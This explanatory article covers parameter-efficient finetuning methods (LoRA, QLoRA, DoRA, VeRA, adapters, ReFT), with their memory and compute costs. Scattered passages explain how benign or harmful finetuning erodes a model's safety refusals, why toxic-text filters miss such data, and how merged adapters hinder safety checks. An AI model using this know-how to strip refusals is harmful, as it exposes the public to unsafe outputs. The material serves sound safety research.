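# Parameter-Efficient Finetuning and Representation Finetuning of Language Models

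## What finetuning changes and what it costs

Finetuning is the further training of a trained language model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to adapt a general model to one field or task, and to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Full finetuning can change every weight, which for a large model takes far more memory than running it. Parameter-efficient finetuning (PEFT) keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small set of parameters, often less than one per cent of the model's size. The leading PEFT method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which dates from 2021. Representation finetuning (ReFT) also keeps the weights frozen, but it learns edits to the vectors the model computes as it runs. *ReFT*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, presented the method at NeurIPS 2024.

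Low-compute finetuning matters for safety because models learn to refuse requests largely through finetuning. Further training can weaken or remove these refusals, even when nobody intends it. A small update can also add refusals or help preserve them.

### Weights and hidden representations

A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). In the original 2017 transformer, *d* was 512. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a kind common in finetuning experiments, it is 4,096.

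Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, gives every token position a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention can add information about the chicken to the vector for "it". The second, the feedforward network, processes each position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative entries of the result to zero, and multiplies by another matrix.

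A language model's weight matrices contain nearly all of its parameters, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. A hidden representation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer, and it varies with the text. LoRA changes the computation at the weight matrices, while ReFT edits the hidden representations directly.

A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), if $h_\ell$ is the hidden representation after layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is that layer's computation, then

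$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The final vector is therefore the token's first vector plus the contributions of all the layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a change at layer 10 affects every later layer, and a small edit in the right place can have a large effect on the output.

At the top of the stack one more matrix turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training compares these probabilities with real text. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the training loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ is

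$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the part of the answer before token *i*. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. The gradient states, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, and the training program moves each parameter a little the other way.

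Pretraining runs this loop over trillions of tokens. Finetuning starts from the pretrained weights and runs it again on perhaps a few thousand examples. Prompting changes the context and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes) but not the parameters (Vassar College course slides, 2025).

### The rank of a matrix

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Take this one:

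$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\2&0&4\\3&0&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The product of the column $(1, 2, 3)$ and the row $(1, 0, 2)$ is a three-by-three matrix, so six numbers are enough to rebuild its nine entries. Multiplying this matrix by any vector $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ gives $(x_1 + 2x_3)$ times $(1, 2, 3)$. Every output therefore lies on one line, and the matrix has rank 1. Adding a second column-times-row product gives a matrix of rank 2, whose outputs fill a plane, provided the new column is not a multiple of the first column and the new row is not a multiple of the first row. A three-by-three matrix can have rank 3 at most.

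A matrix with *m* rows, *n* columns and low rank *r* can be stored as *r* columns and *r* rows, which takes only *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of rank 4 therefore takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes the change that LoRA learns as a sum of *r* products, each a column times a row.

### Counting the memory

The usual count of training memory comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), which reported that a model with 1.5 billion parameters took up 3 GB but could not be trained on a 32 GB graphics card. Most of the extra memory holds numbers needed only for training. In 16-bit precision, each weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient takes another 2. Because a single update is often too small to register in 16 bits, the training program also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, which takes 4 bytes.

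The rest belongs to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The common choice is Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2.$$

Adam changes each parameter roughly in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$, which steadies the steps. The moments $m$ and $v$ take 4 bytes each, bringing the total to 16 bytes per parameter. The table shows the resulting memory for a model with 8 billion parameters, first under full finetuning and then with the model frozen in 16-bit precision and 56 million new trainable parameters added (0.7 per cent of its size).

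| Held in memory | Bytes per trained parameter | Full finetuning | Frozen model, 0.7% trainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB | 16.1 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 16 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 32 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Adam, first moment | 4 | 32 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Adam, second moment | 4 | 32 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Total before activations | 16 | 128 GB | about 17 GB |

Nearly all of the 17 GB is the frozen model, which anyone running the model has to load anyway. This agrees with the experience of Thinking Machines Lab, a company that trains and finetunes models. It found that full finetuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators (the chips that do the computing) as generating text from the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than generating text. LoRA reduces computation by much less, to about 67 per cent of what full finetuning needs, according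 to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results.

The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is one convention among several. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same breakdown as Rajbhandari and colleagues. *BAdam* (2024) gives 18 bytes because its count uses 32-bit gradients, which would bring the 8-billion-parameter model to 144 GB. Newer optimizers need much less memory. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compresses the master copy and the moments to reach 7 bytes per parameter, or 5 if the program discards each gradient immediately after use, with no measurable loss of quality in the paper's tests. At 7 bytes, the same model needs 56 GB, so full finetuning takes a little over three times the memory of the frozen version, compared with more than seven times under the 16-byte count.

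None of these counts includes the activations. Many of them must stay in memory until the gradients are computed, and their number depends on how much text is processed at once. When Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B in the standard way, memory peaked at 175 GiB (about 188 GB), well above the 128 GB in the table. Their own optimizer reduced the peak to 113 GiB. Activations took a larger share in Rajbhandari and colleagues' example, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed about 60 GB for activations when processing 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each, compared with 24 GB for everything in the 16-byte count. Storing only some of the activations and recomputing the others reduced the 60 GB to about 8 GB but required a third more computation.

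Freezing the weights does little to reduce activation memory. To find the gradient for a small trained matrix, the program still needs the matrix's input vector and must still pass the error signal back through the frozen layers above. According to *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026), the base model's activations grow with the product of batch size, text length, vector width and number of layers, and they dominate peak memory during PEFT. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and presents a variant of LoRA that lowers total peak memory by up to roughly 20 per cent. Someone who finetunes on long documents will therefore see a smaller proportional saving than the drop from 128 GB to 17 GB.

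### Where a small trained part can act

A small set of trained parameters can act on the weights, on the input or on the hidden representations.

LoRA acts on the weights by adding a low-rank matrix to a frozen weight matrix, and the model applies the sum to every token. Bottleneck adapters, an older method, insert small new layers between the existing ones. They only loosely count as acting on the weights, since they add new weights and leave the old matrices unchanged.

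Soft prompts are input vectors that gradient descent tunes directly. Unlike the fixed word vectors in an ordinary prompt, they need not match any word. Prefix tuning, a related method, places trained vectors inside the attention part of every layer (*A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, 2025).

ReFT learns a function that replaces the hidden representation at a chosen layer and token position with an altered version of it. Steering vectors are a simpler, related method in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the hidden representations to change the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues point out that LoRA cannot act directly on the residual stream, because the stream is a sum and has no weights to which LoRA could add a matrix.

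Weight finetuning and representation finetuning are less distinct than their names suggest. If a weight matrix $W$ turns a vector $x$ into $Wx$, then adding $\Delta W$ to the matrix adds the vector $\Delta W x$ to its output. A rank-4 weight change therefore also edits the vectors that the layer produces, always within the same four-dimensional subspace. The practical difference is that a weight change applies at every position, whereas ReFT can be limited to a few tokens of the prompt.

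### Safety training and how researchers measure it

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, including harmful text. Safety training makes it refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. This usually starts with finetuning on example conversations, followed by training on human preferences between answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as routing. In this account, pretraining has already given the model general knowledge and internal representations of harmful content, and safety training connects those representations to a refusal instead of a compliant answer, without removing the harmful knowledge.

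The refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that the model declines. On harmful requests developers want it high, and on harmless ones they want it near zero. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. For a set $H$ of such requests, Guo and colleagues compute it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge rates the reply to } x \text{ unsafe}\big],$$

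where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and the judge is itself a language model. The word "attack" can mislead, since the requests may be perfectly plain ones with no trick in them. Nor do the two rates on harmful requests have to add up to 100 per cent: a rambling or useless reply may be neither a refusal nor unsafe. And since the result depends on the requests and on the judge, figures from two papers that used different ones are hard to compare.

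Harmful finetuning trains a model on examples of complying with harmful requests. Benign finetuning uses data with no harmful content, such as mathematics problems or ordinary instructions. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the benign data also contain no examples of refusals. A company that lets customers finetune its model can screen their data with toxic-text filters, which catch many explicitly harmful examples, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes. These filters miss benign data that weaken refusals, because those data contain no toxic text.

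Finetuning on benign data can weaken refusals because the loss is computed only on the finetuning examples. If none of them is a harmful request, the loss doesn't rise when the model stops refusing. The parameters that gradient descent changes to improve answers on mathematics also help compute the reply to a request for a weapon recipe, so refusals survive only to the extent that the updates happen not to affect them. Researchers disagree about why refusals often don't survive. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists several proposals from earlier work, including that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply, or that its effects lie in a small part of the weights.

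Finetuning can weaken a model's safety even when the original weights are frozen. Those weights keep everything they learned in safety training, and removing the adapter (the small trained part) restores the original model, but while the adapter is attached, the reply depends on both. Even a low-rank update may be enough to disrupt refusal, which seems to depend on only a few directions in the hidden representations, called the refusal subspace. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA finetuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced the safety of both models tested, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than finetuning on harmful data did.

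## LoRA: learning a low-rank change to the weights

In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) sought a way to adapt GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to many tasks. A fully finetuned copy takes 350 GB, so storing one for each of a hundred tasks would take 35 TB. Earlier research had found that finetuning still works when restricted to a small random subspace of a model's parameters. Hu and colleagues guessed from this that the change finetuning makes to each weight matrix has a low rank, so they designed LoRA to learn only low-rank changes.

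### From one large change to two thin matrices

Take a frozen weight matrix $W$ that turns an input vector $x$ of $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers into an output of $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers. Full finetuning would end with $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ has as many entries as $W$. LoRA writes the change as a product:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $A$ is an $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix and $B$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix. The rank $r$ and the constant $\alpha$ are hyperparameters. Gradient descent changes only $A$ and $B$.

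The program never has to build $BA$ during training, because it can multiply from the right:

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax).$$

With $r = 8$ and vectors of 4,096 numbers, $A$ reduces the input to eight numbers and $B$ expands those eight back to 4,096.

For example, let $W$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, and let $\alpha/r = 1$, $A = (1\;\;1)$ and $B$ be the column $(0,\ 0.5)$. For $x = (3, 1)$, $Ax$ is 4 and $B(Ax)$ is $(0, 2)$. Adding $Wx = x = (3, 1)$ gives the output $(3, 3)$.

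At the start of training $B$ is all zeros and $A$ holds small random numbers. The product is then zero, so finetuning begins from exactly the original model. Starting both matrices at zero would also give a zero product, but training would never get going. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G,$$

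where $\top$ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Each gradient contains the other matrix as a factor, so if both were zero, both gradients would be zero too. With a random $A$, the first step moves $B$ and leaves $A$ where it is.

The same formulas show what the low rank leaves out. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, full finetuning would change $W$ by $-\eta G$ in the first step. LoRA changes it by

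$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} G A^{\top} A.$$

The factor $A^{\top}A$ has rank at most $r$, so it keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the $r$ random rows of $A$. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes LoRA as a gradient compressor. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the documentation for the company's finetuning service, treats the low rank as fairly unimportant and describes LoRA as a random projection of the parameters that happens to take little compute. This describes the first training steps well, but later $A$ changes too, and the directions are no longer random.

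### Merging the change into the model

After training, a developer can compute $W'$ once, store it in place of $W$ and throw $A$ and $B$ away. In the tiny case above, the merged matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by $(3, 1)$ gives $(3, 3)$ as before. Since $W'$ has the same shape as $W$, the merged model needs no more memory or time than the original. To change tasks, Hu and colleagues subtract one product and add another. Bottleneck adapters cannot merge in this way, because a nonlinear function sits between their two matrices and no single matrix can reproduce it.

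Merging makes a finetuned model harder to check for safety. A separate adapter is a complete record of what finetuning changed, and the developer can detach it or edit it before use. Safe LoRA, for example, edits the adapter to protect the model's refusals. Someone who receives only the merged weights would first have to find the original model and subtract its weights.

### Counting the trained numbers and the computation

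The LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ together have $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ entries, so their size is proportional to the rank $r$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension. For a square matrix $W$ of that size, $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 in total, which is 0.39 per cent of the 16,777,216 entries in $W$.

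The number of parameters trained across a whole model depends on which weight matrices get a low-rank pair. Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers at rank 4. The adapter took up 35 MB, and training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The term "parameter-efficient" also covers much larger adapters, such as the one Thinking Machines Lab trained by putting rank-256 pairs on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which had 700 million parameters, nearly 9 per cent of the model's size.

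The saving in computation, about a third, comes from a single step of the training loop. Thinking Machines Lab counts multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) for an $N$-by-$N$ matrix and one token. Full finetuning needs three operations, each of which costs $N^2$:

- computing the output $Wx$;
- passing the error signal back through $W$ to the layers below;
- computing the gradient of $W$ itself.

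LoRA still needs the output and the error signal, frozen matrix or not, but it can skip the gradient of $W$. In exchange it does all three operations for $A$ and for $B$. Each of these has $Nr$ entries, so each costs $3Nr$, and the total is $2N^2 + 6Nr$. As a share of full finetuning that is

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}.$$

With $N = 4{,}096$, the share is 0.67 at rank 8 and 0.79 at rank 256. It would reach 1 at a rank of about 683, a sixth of $N$.

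He and colleagues write that, contrary to popular belief, LoRA adds computation in training as well as in inference. This is plainly right for the forward pass, because an unmerged adapter adds a little computation to that of the original matrix. But for training as a whole, their claim conflicts with the count above, which seems more reliable because it lists each operation, while He and colleagues give no derivation. The count is still a best case for LoRA. If the program saves memory by recomputing activations, both methods need a second forward pass, and LoRA's computation rises to about three quarters of full finetuning's. The count also leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

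When training GPT-3, Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each graphics card with LoRA and 32.5 with full finetuning. LoRA therefore cut the time per token by a quarter, somewhat less than the third expected from the count. According to He and colleagues, the overhead arises mainly when training on a single card. When training is spread over many cards, LoRA recovers some of the lost speed because the cards exchange far fewer gradients.

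### The learning rate and the 1/r factor

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high as full finetuning does. Thinking Machines Lab tried a range of rates for both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found a best-fit ratio of 9.8. For runs under about a hundred steps, a ratio near 15 seemed to work better, though the company calls that evidence anecdotal. This may be because $B$ starts at zero. While $B$ is tiny, changes to $A$ hardly affect the product, so training moves slowly at first and speeds up as $B$ grows.

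Nobody has a good explanation for the factor of ten. Thinking Machines Lab tried to derive the ratio and got the width of the model's vectors divided by $2\alpha$. That would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and $\alpha = 32$, and it would change from model to model, but the measured ratio did not.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, people often switch their code from full finetuning to LoRA, keep the old learning rate and wrongly conclude that LoRA works badly. So when a paper reports a poor result for LoRA, the learning rate is the first thing to check. For a 3-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face's guide sets a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA, ten times the 0.000001 it sets for full finetuning.

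The factor $1/r$ lets the same learning rate serve for different ranks. Write the product as a sum of columns times rows,

$$BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}.$$

All $r$ terms start in the same way and receive the same gradient, so on average the first step changes each of them by the same amount. Without the $1/r$ factor, a rank-256 adapter would move the weights 256 times as far as a rank-1 adapter in that step. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, whose expected size doesn't depend on the number of terms. When Thinking Machines Lab tested this, the loss curves for different ranks were so similar early in training that they worried about a bug. Over longer runs, the best learning rate did vary with rank, but by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

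Because of this averaging, comparing published settings by $\alpha/r$ can be misleading. One example in Hugging Face's guide uses $\alpha = 16$ and rank 256, and another uses $\alpha = 32$ and rank 1. Their multipliers, 0.0625 and 32, differ by a factor of 512, but at the same learning rate the first steps would differ only by the factor of two in $\alpha$.

The choice of $\alpha$ varies. Hu and colleagues set it to the first rank they tried and kept it fixed, because tuning $\alpha$ under Adam is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab kept it at 32. He and colleagues cite experiments that favour $\alpha = 2r$, because with a constant $\alpha$ the learned change may stay low in rank even when $r$ is large. This cancels the $1/r$ factor, so the learning rate may need retuning whenever the rank changes.

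Small ranks were enough in the original tests. With two attention matrices adapted per layer, GPT-3 turned questions into database queries with 73.4 per cent accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5 per cent at rank 64, a difference well within the usual variation of about half a point. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and thought it would probably fail when finetuning on a language absent from pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab uses rank 32 by default and offers a rough rule for larger datasets, that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank 32 on every matrix gives about 88 million parameters, enough by this rule for about 88 million tokens of answers. Even at a sufficient rank, whether LoRA does as well as full finetuning depends on the data and the task.

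### Which matrices to adapt

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the feedforward networks, for simplicity and to save parameters. Many later papers did the same. Hu and colleagues also found that spreading the trainable parameters across attention matrices worked better than concentrating them in one. Rank 8 on the matrix that produces attention's queries gave 70.4 per cent on the database task, while rank 4 on both that matrix and the one that produces its values gave 73.7 per cent with the same number of trainable parameters.

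Thinking Machines Lab tested the larger choice between attention and the feedforward network, which it calls by its other common name, MLP (multilayer perceptron). Comparing the two at equal rank would be unfair, because the feedforward matrices are bigger and the same rank trains more numbers there. So the company also compared configurations of nearly equal size on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Matrices adapted | Rank | Trained parameters |
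|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 256 | 0.25 billion |
| MLP only | 128 | 0.24 billion |
| MLP only | 256 | 0.49 billion |
| All | 256 | 0.70 billion |

Attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did clearly worse than MLP-only LoRA at rank 128, despite having slightly more parameters. Applying LoRA to both attention and the MLP did no better than applying it to the MLP alone. The company chose the best learning rate for each configuration separately, so poor tuning, the most common flaw in such comparisons, doesn't explain the difference. It saw the same ordering in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feedforward networks, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

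Thinking Machines Lab offers one possible explanation. Early in finetuning, how much a step on one example changes the model's answer to another depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients, which is a sum over all the parameters. The feedforward networks dominate that sum because they hold most of the parameters. Leaving them out makes LoRA's early steps unlike those of full finetuning, and raising the rank on the attention matrices can't correct the difference.

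*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) had already found that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model needed LoRA on all the linear layers (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix) to match full finetuning, while the rank made no difference. Unlike in Thinking Machines Lab's results, adapting attention and MLP layers together beat adapting the MLP layers alone. Both recommend adapting every matrix, which is the safe default either way. A paper that tests attention-only LoRA may therefore understate how much LoRA can do, whether to make a model safer or less safe.

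### QLoRA: storing the frozen matrix in 4 bits

In LoRA training, most of the memory that remains goes to the frozen weights. QLoRA shrinks those and leaves the adapter alone:

$$W'x = \operatorname{deq}(Q)\,x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

$Q$ is a 4-bit version of $W$, and $\operatorname{deq}$ ("dequantize") converts it back to 16 bits just before each multiplication. $A$ and $B$ stay in 16 bits, and training updates only them.

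Four bits can distinguish 16 values. To store a matrix in this form, the program splits it into blocks of 64 weights and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that every weight falls between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25 before rounding. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so Dettmers and colleagues placed the levels closer together near zero, where most of the weights are. They called the result 4-bit NormalFloat.

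Each block also needs its own divisor. A 32-bit divisor adds half a bit per weight, so the program quantizes the divisors too, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. At a total of about 4.13 bits per weight, a model with 65 billion parameters takes up roughly 34 GB, compared with 130 GB in 16-bit precision. Dettmers and colleagues needed less than 48 GB of memory to finetune such a model, while full finetuning takes more than 780 GB by their count.

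Rounding every weight to one of 16 levels lowers accuracy, but finetuning afterwards seems to make up for the loss. The QLoRA paper reports results for LLaMA models of four sizes, finetuned on two instruction datasets and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects. The average score was 53.1 per cent with QLoRA and 53.0 with LoRA on 16-bit weights. QLoRA could still do worse on other kinds of benchmark, and the larger models were compared only with 16-bit LoRA because full finetuning at that size was too expensive.

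For a 7-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues measured 5,048 MB for the 4-bit weights and 26 MB for a typical set of LoRA parameters, so adapting every layer adds almost no memory. Merging is more awkward than in plain LoRA because the sum of $\operatorname{deq}(Q)$ and the learned product is a 16-bit matrix. Storing that matrix in 4 bits requires rounding it again, which also rounds the learned change.

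QLoRA matters for safety mainly because it made finetuning accessible to so many people. Dettmers and colleagues used it to train a 33-billion-parameter chatbot in under 12 hours on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The same hardware is enough to finetune away a model's refusals. The method is still routinely used, for example in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026).

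### DoRA: separating length from direction

Each column of a weight matrix is a vector, with a length and a direction. The column $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, measured how much finetuning changes each of the two. They worked with VL-BART, a model for images and text, and compared its attention matrices across layers and training steps. In LoRA, larger changes in direction came with larger changes in length. Full finetuning showed the opposite tendency: where one changed a lot, the other tended to change less. They suspected that LoRA struggles to learn the two together, and gave each its own parameters:

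$$W' = m\,\frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert_c}.$$

The denominator divides each column by its length, leaving only its direction, and the trained vector $m$ then sets the column's new length. At the start of training, $m$ holds the original lengths and $BA$ is zero, so $W'$ equals $W$. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 8, $m$ adds 4,096 parameters to LoRA's 65,536. $W'$ is still a single matrix, so the update can still be merged into the weights.

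Liu and colleagues report that DoRA scores 1.0 to 4.4 points higher than LoRA on commonsense questions, depending on the LLaMA model. But DoRA needs more computing resources during training, because dividing by the column lengths requires the whole matrix $W + BA$. He and colleagues point out that the program therefore can't use LoRA's shortcut of computing $Ax$ first and then multiplying by $B$. *CrossVLA* (2026) compared the two methods at rank 32 on a 7-billion-parameter model that controls robots. DoRA had only slightly more trainable parameters (34.08 million against 33.55 million), but its peak memory was 26.17 GB, compared with 17.93 GB for LoRA. In DoRA, $A$ and $B$ still grow with the size of the weight matrix, so *ChainDoRA* (2026) replaces them with a more compact factorization while keeping the separation of length and direction.

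### VeRA: training only scaling factors

VeRA freezes $A$ and $B$ too. Both keep their random starting values, and all the adapted matrices in the model share them. Training adjusts two vectors per matrix, which the formula places on the diagonals of otherwise empty matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\operatorname{diag}(b)\,B\,\operatorname{diag}(d)\,A.$$

The $r$ numbers in $d$ scale the random directions, and the numbers in $b$ scale the entries of the output. Each additional unit of rank adds one trained number, where LoRA would add 8,192 for a matrix of this size, so VeRA can use high ranks. At rank 256 it trains 4,352 numbers for our matrix, about a fifteenth of what LoRA trains at rank 8. LoRA-SB, another variant in the survey by He and colleagues, trains only an $r$-by-$r$ matrix between a frozen $B$ and a frozen $A$. At rank 8 this matrix has 64 numbers, however large $W$ is.

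| Method | Weight matrix in use | Numbers trained for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | $W + \Delta W$ | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | 65,536 |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | $\operatorname{deq}(Q) + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | 65,536 |
| DoRA, rank 8 | $m\,(W + BA)/\lVert W + BA \rVert_c$ | 69,632 |
| VeRA, rank 256 | $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\operatorname{diag}(b)B\operatorname{diag}(d)A$ | 4,352 |

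Such small adapters save very little training memory compared with LoRA, because LoRA's parameters took only 26 MB, while the frozen weights took 5 GB. They help mostly when storing or sending thousands of adapters.

Claims that a variant is more accurate than LoRA deserve some suspicion. Researchers who tune their own method carefully but run LoRA at a default learning rate will tend to find an improvement even if there is none. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods under one protocol and concluded that badly chosen learning rates had created a false impression of progress. Plain LoRA often matched or beat the newer methods once each had a suitable rate. In more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on language and image tasks, He and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. Neither result rules out every reported gain, and *Learning Rate Matters* did find small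 advantages for particular variants in some situations.

### Serving many adapters from one model

Merging suits a model that does one job. It works less well for a company that hosts finetuned models for hundreds of customers, because each merged model is a full-size copy that takes up its own memory. Requests for different merged models also can't share a batch, the group of texts that a server processes together for efficiency.

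The alternative is to leave the adapters unmerged. Suppose a batch contains requests from three customers, each with an adapter $(A_j, B_j)$. For a request from customer $j$, each adapted layer has to compute

$$W x + \frac{\alpha}{r}B_j(A_j x).$$

The term $Wx$ uses the same matrix for every request, so the server computes it for the whole batch in one large multiplication. It then uses each request's own thin matrices to compute the correction and adds it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the correction takes 0.39 per cent more multiply-adds at rank 8 and 12.5 per cent more at rank 256. Hu and colleagues mentioned this option in 2021 for cases where some delay is acceptable. A later system called Punica made it efficient, and according to Thinking Machines Lab, the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now include it.

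The storage problem that Hu and colleagues began with then almost disappears. One copy of GPT-3 and a hundred 35 MB adapters take about 354 GB, while a hundred full copies take 35 TB. But a safety test of the shared model is weak evidence of how it will behave with a particular customer's adapter attached, so the host would have to test each adapter separately.

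## Adapters, soft prompts and scaling vectors

Several PEFT methods are older than LoRA. *A Note on LoRA* (2024) states that the bottleneck adapter was the predominant one in 2020. Other methods train vectors that the model processes as if they were part of the text, or train only scaling factors or bias terms. Where the trained parameters enter the computation determines whether a developer can merge them into the model's weights or must run extra computation for every request.

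### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put two small modules into every transformer layer, one after attention and one after the feedforward network. Each module takes the vector $h$ that this part of the layer has just produced, before the layer adds it to the residual stream, and computes

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}h + b_{\text{down}}) + b_{\text{up}}.$$

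$W_{\text{down}}$ maps the $d$ numbers in $h$ to a much smaller set of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the bottleneck size. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on those $m$ numbers, $W_{\text{up}}$ maps them back to $d$ numbers, and the module adds the result to $h$. Training starts with both matrices close to zero, so $h'$ is almost equal to $h$ and the model behaves as before. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the modules' initial outputs differed too much from their inputs.

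One module has $2md + d + m$ parameters, and a layer has two modules. In BERT-large, a 330-million-parameter model from 2018, the hidden size $d$ is 1,024. A bottleneck $m$ of 64 then gives 132,160 parameters per module, 264,320 per layer and 6.3 million over 24 layers, or 1.9 per cent of the model. Houlsby and colleagues, who also trained the normalization parameters and a final classification layer, report 2.1 per cent for this bottleneck size and a usual range of 0.5 to 8 per cent. Later work used one module per layer. According to *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), a single module after the feedforward network did as well as two.

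The nonlinear function $\sigma$ prevents the module from being merged into a weight matrix. A matrix that turns $h$ into $v$ must turn $-h$ into $-v$, but the module doesn't always do this. For example, if $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, the biases are zero, and $W_{\text{down}}h$ has only positive entries, the module adds something to $h$ and nothing to $-h$. The module therefore has to run as a separate step, and the rest of the layer can't continue until it finishes.

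Waiting for adapter layers to run slows a model more than their small number of multiplications suggests. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on one graphics card. With a single text of 128 tokens, the two-module design raised the time for one pass by 30 per cent, from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds. With 32 texts of 512 tokens and smaller adapters, the increase was only 3 per cent, because the card had enough work to do in parallel. The test dates from 2021 and comes from the developers of a rival method, but extra layers still have to run one after another on newer hardware.

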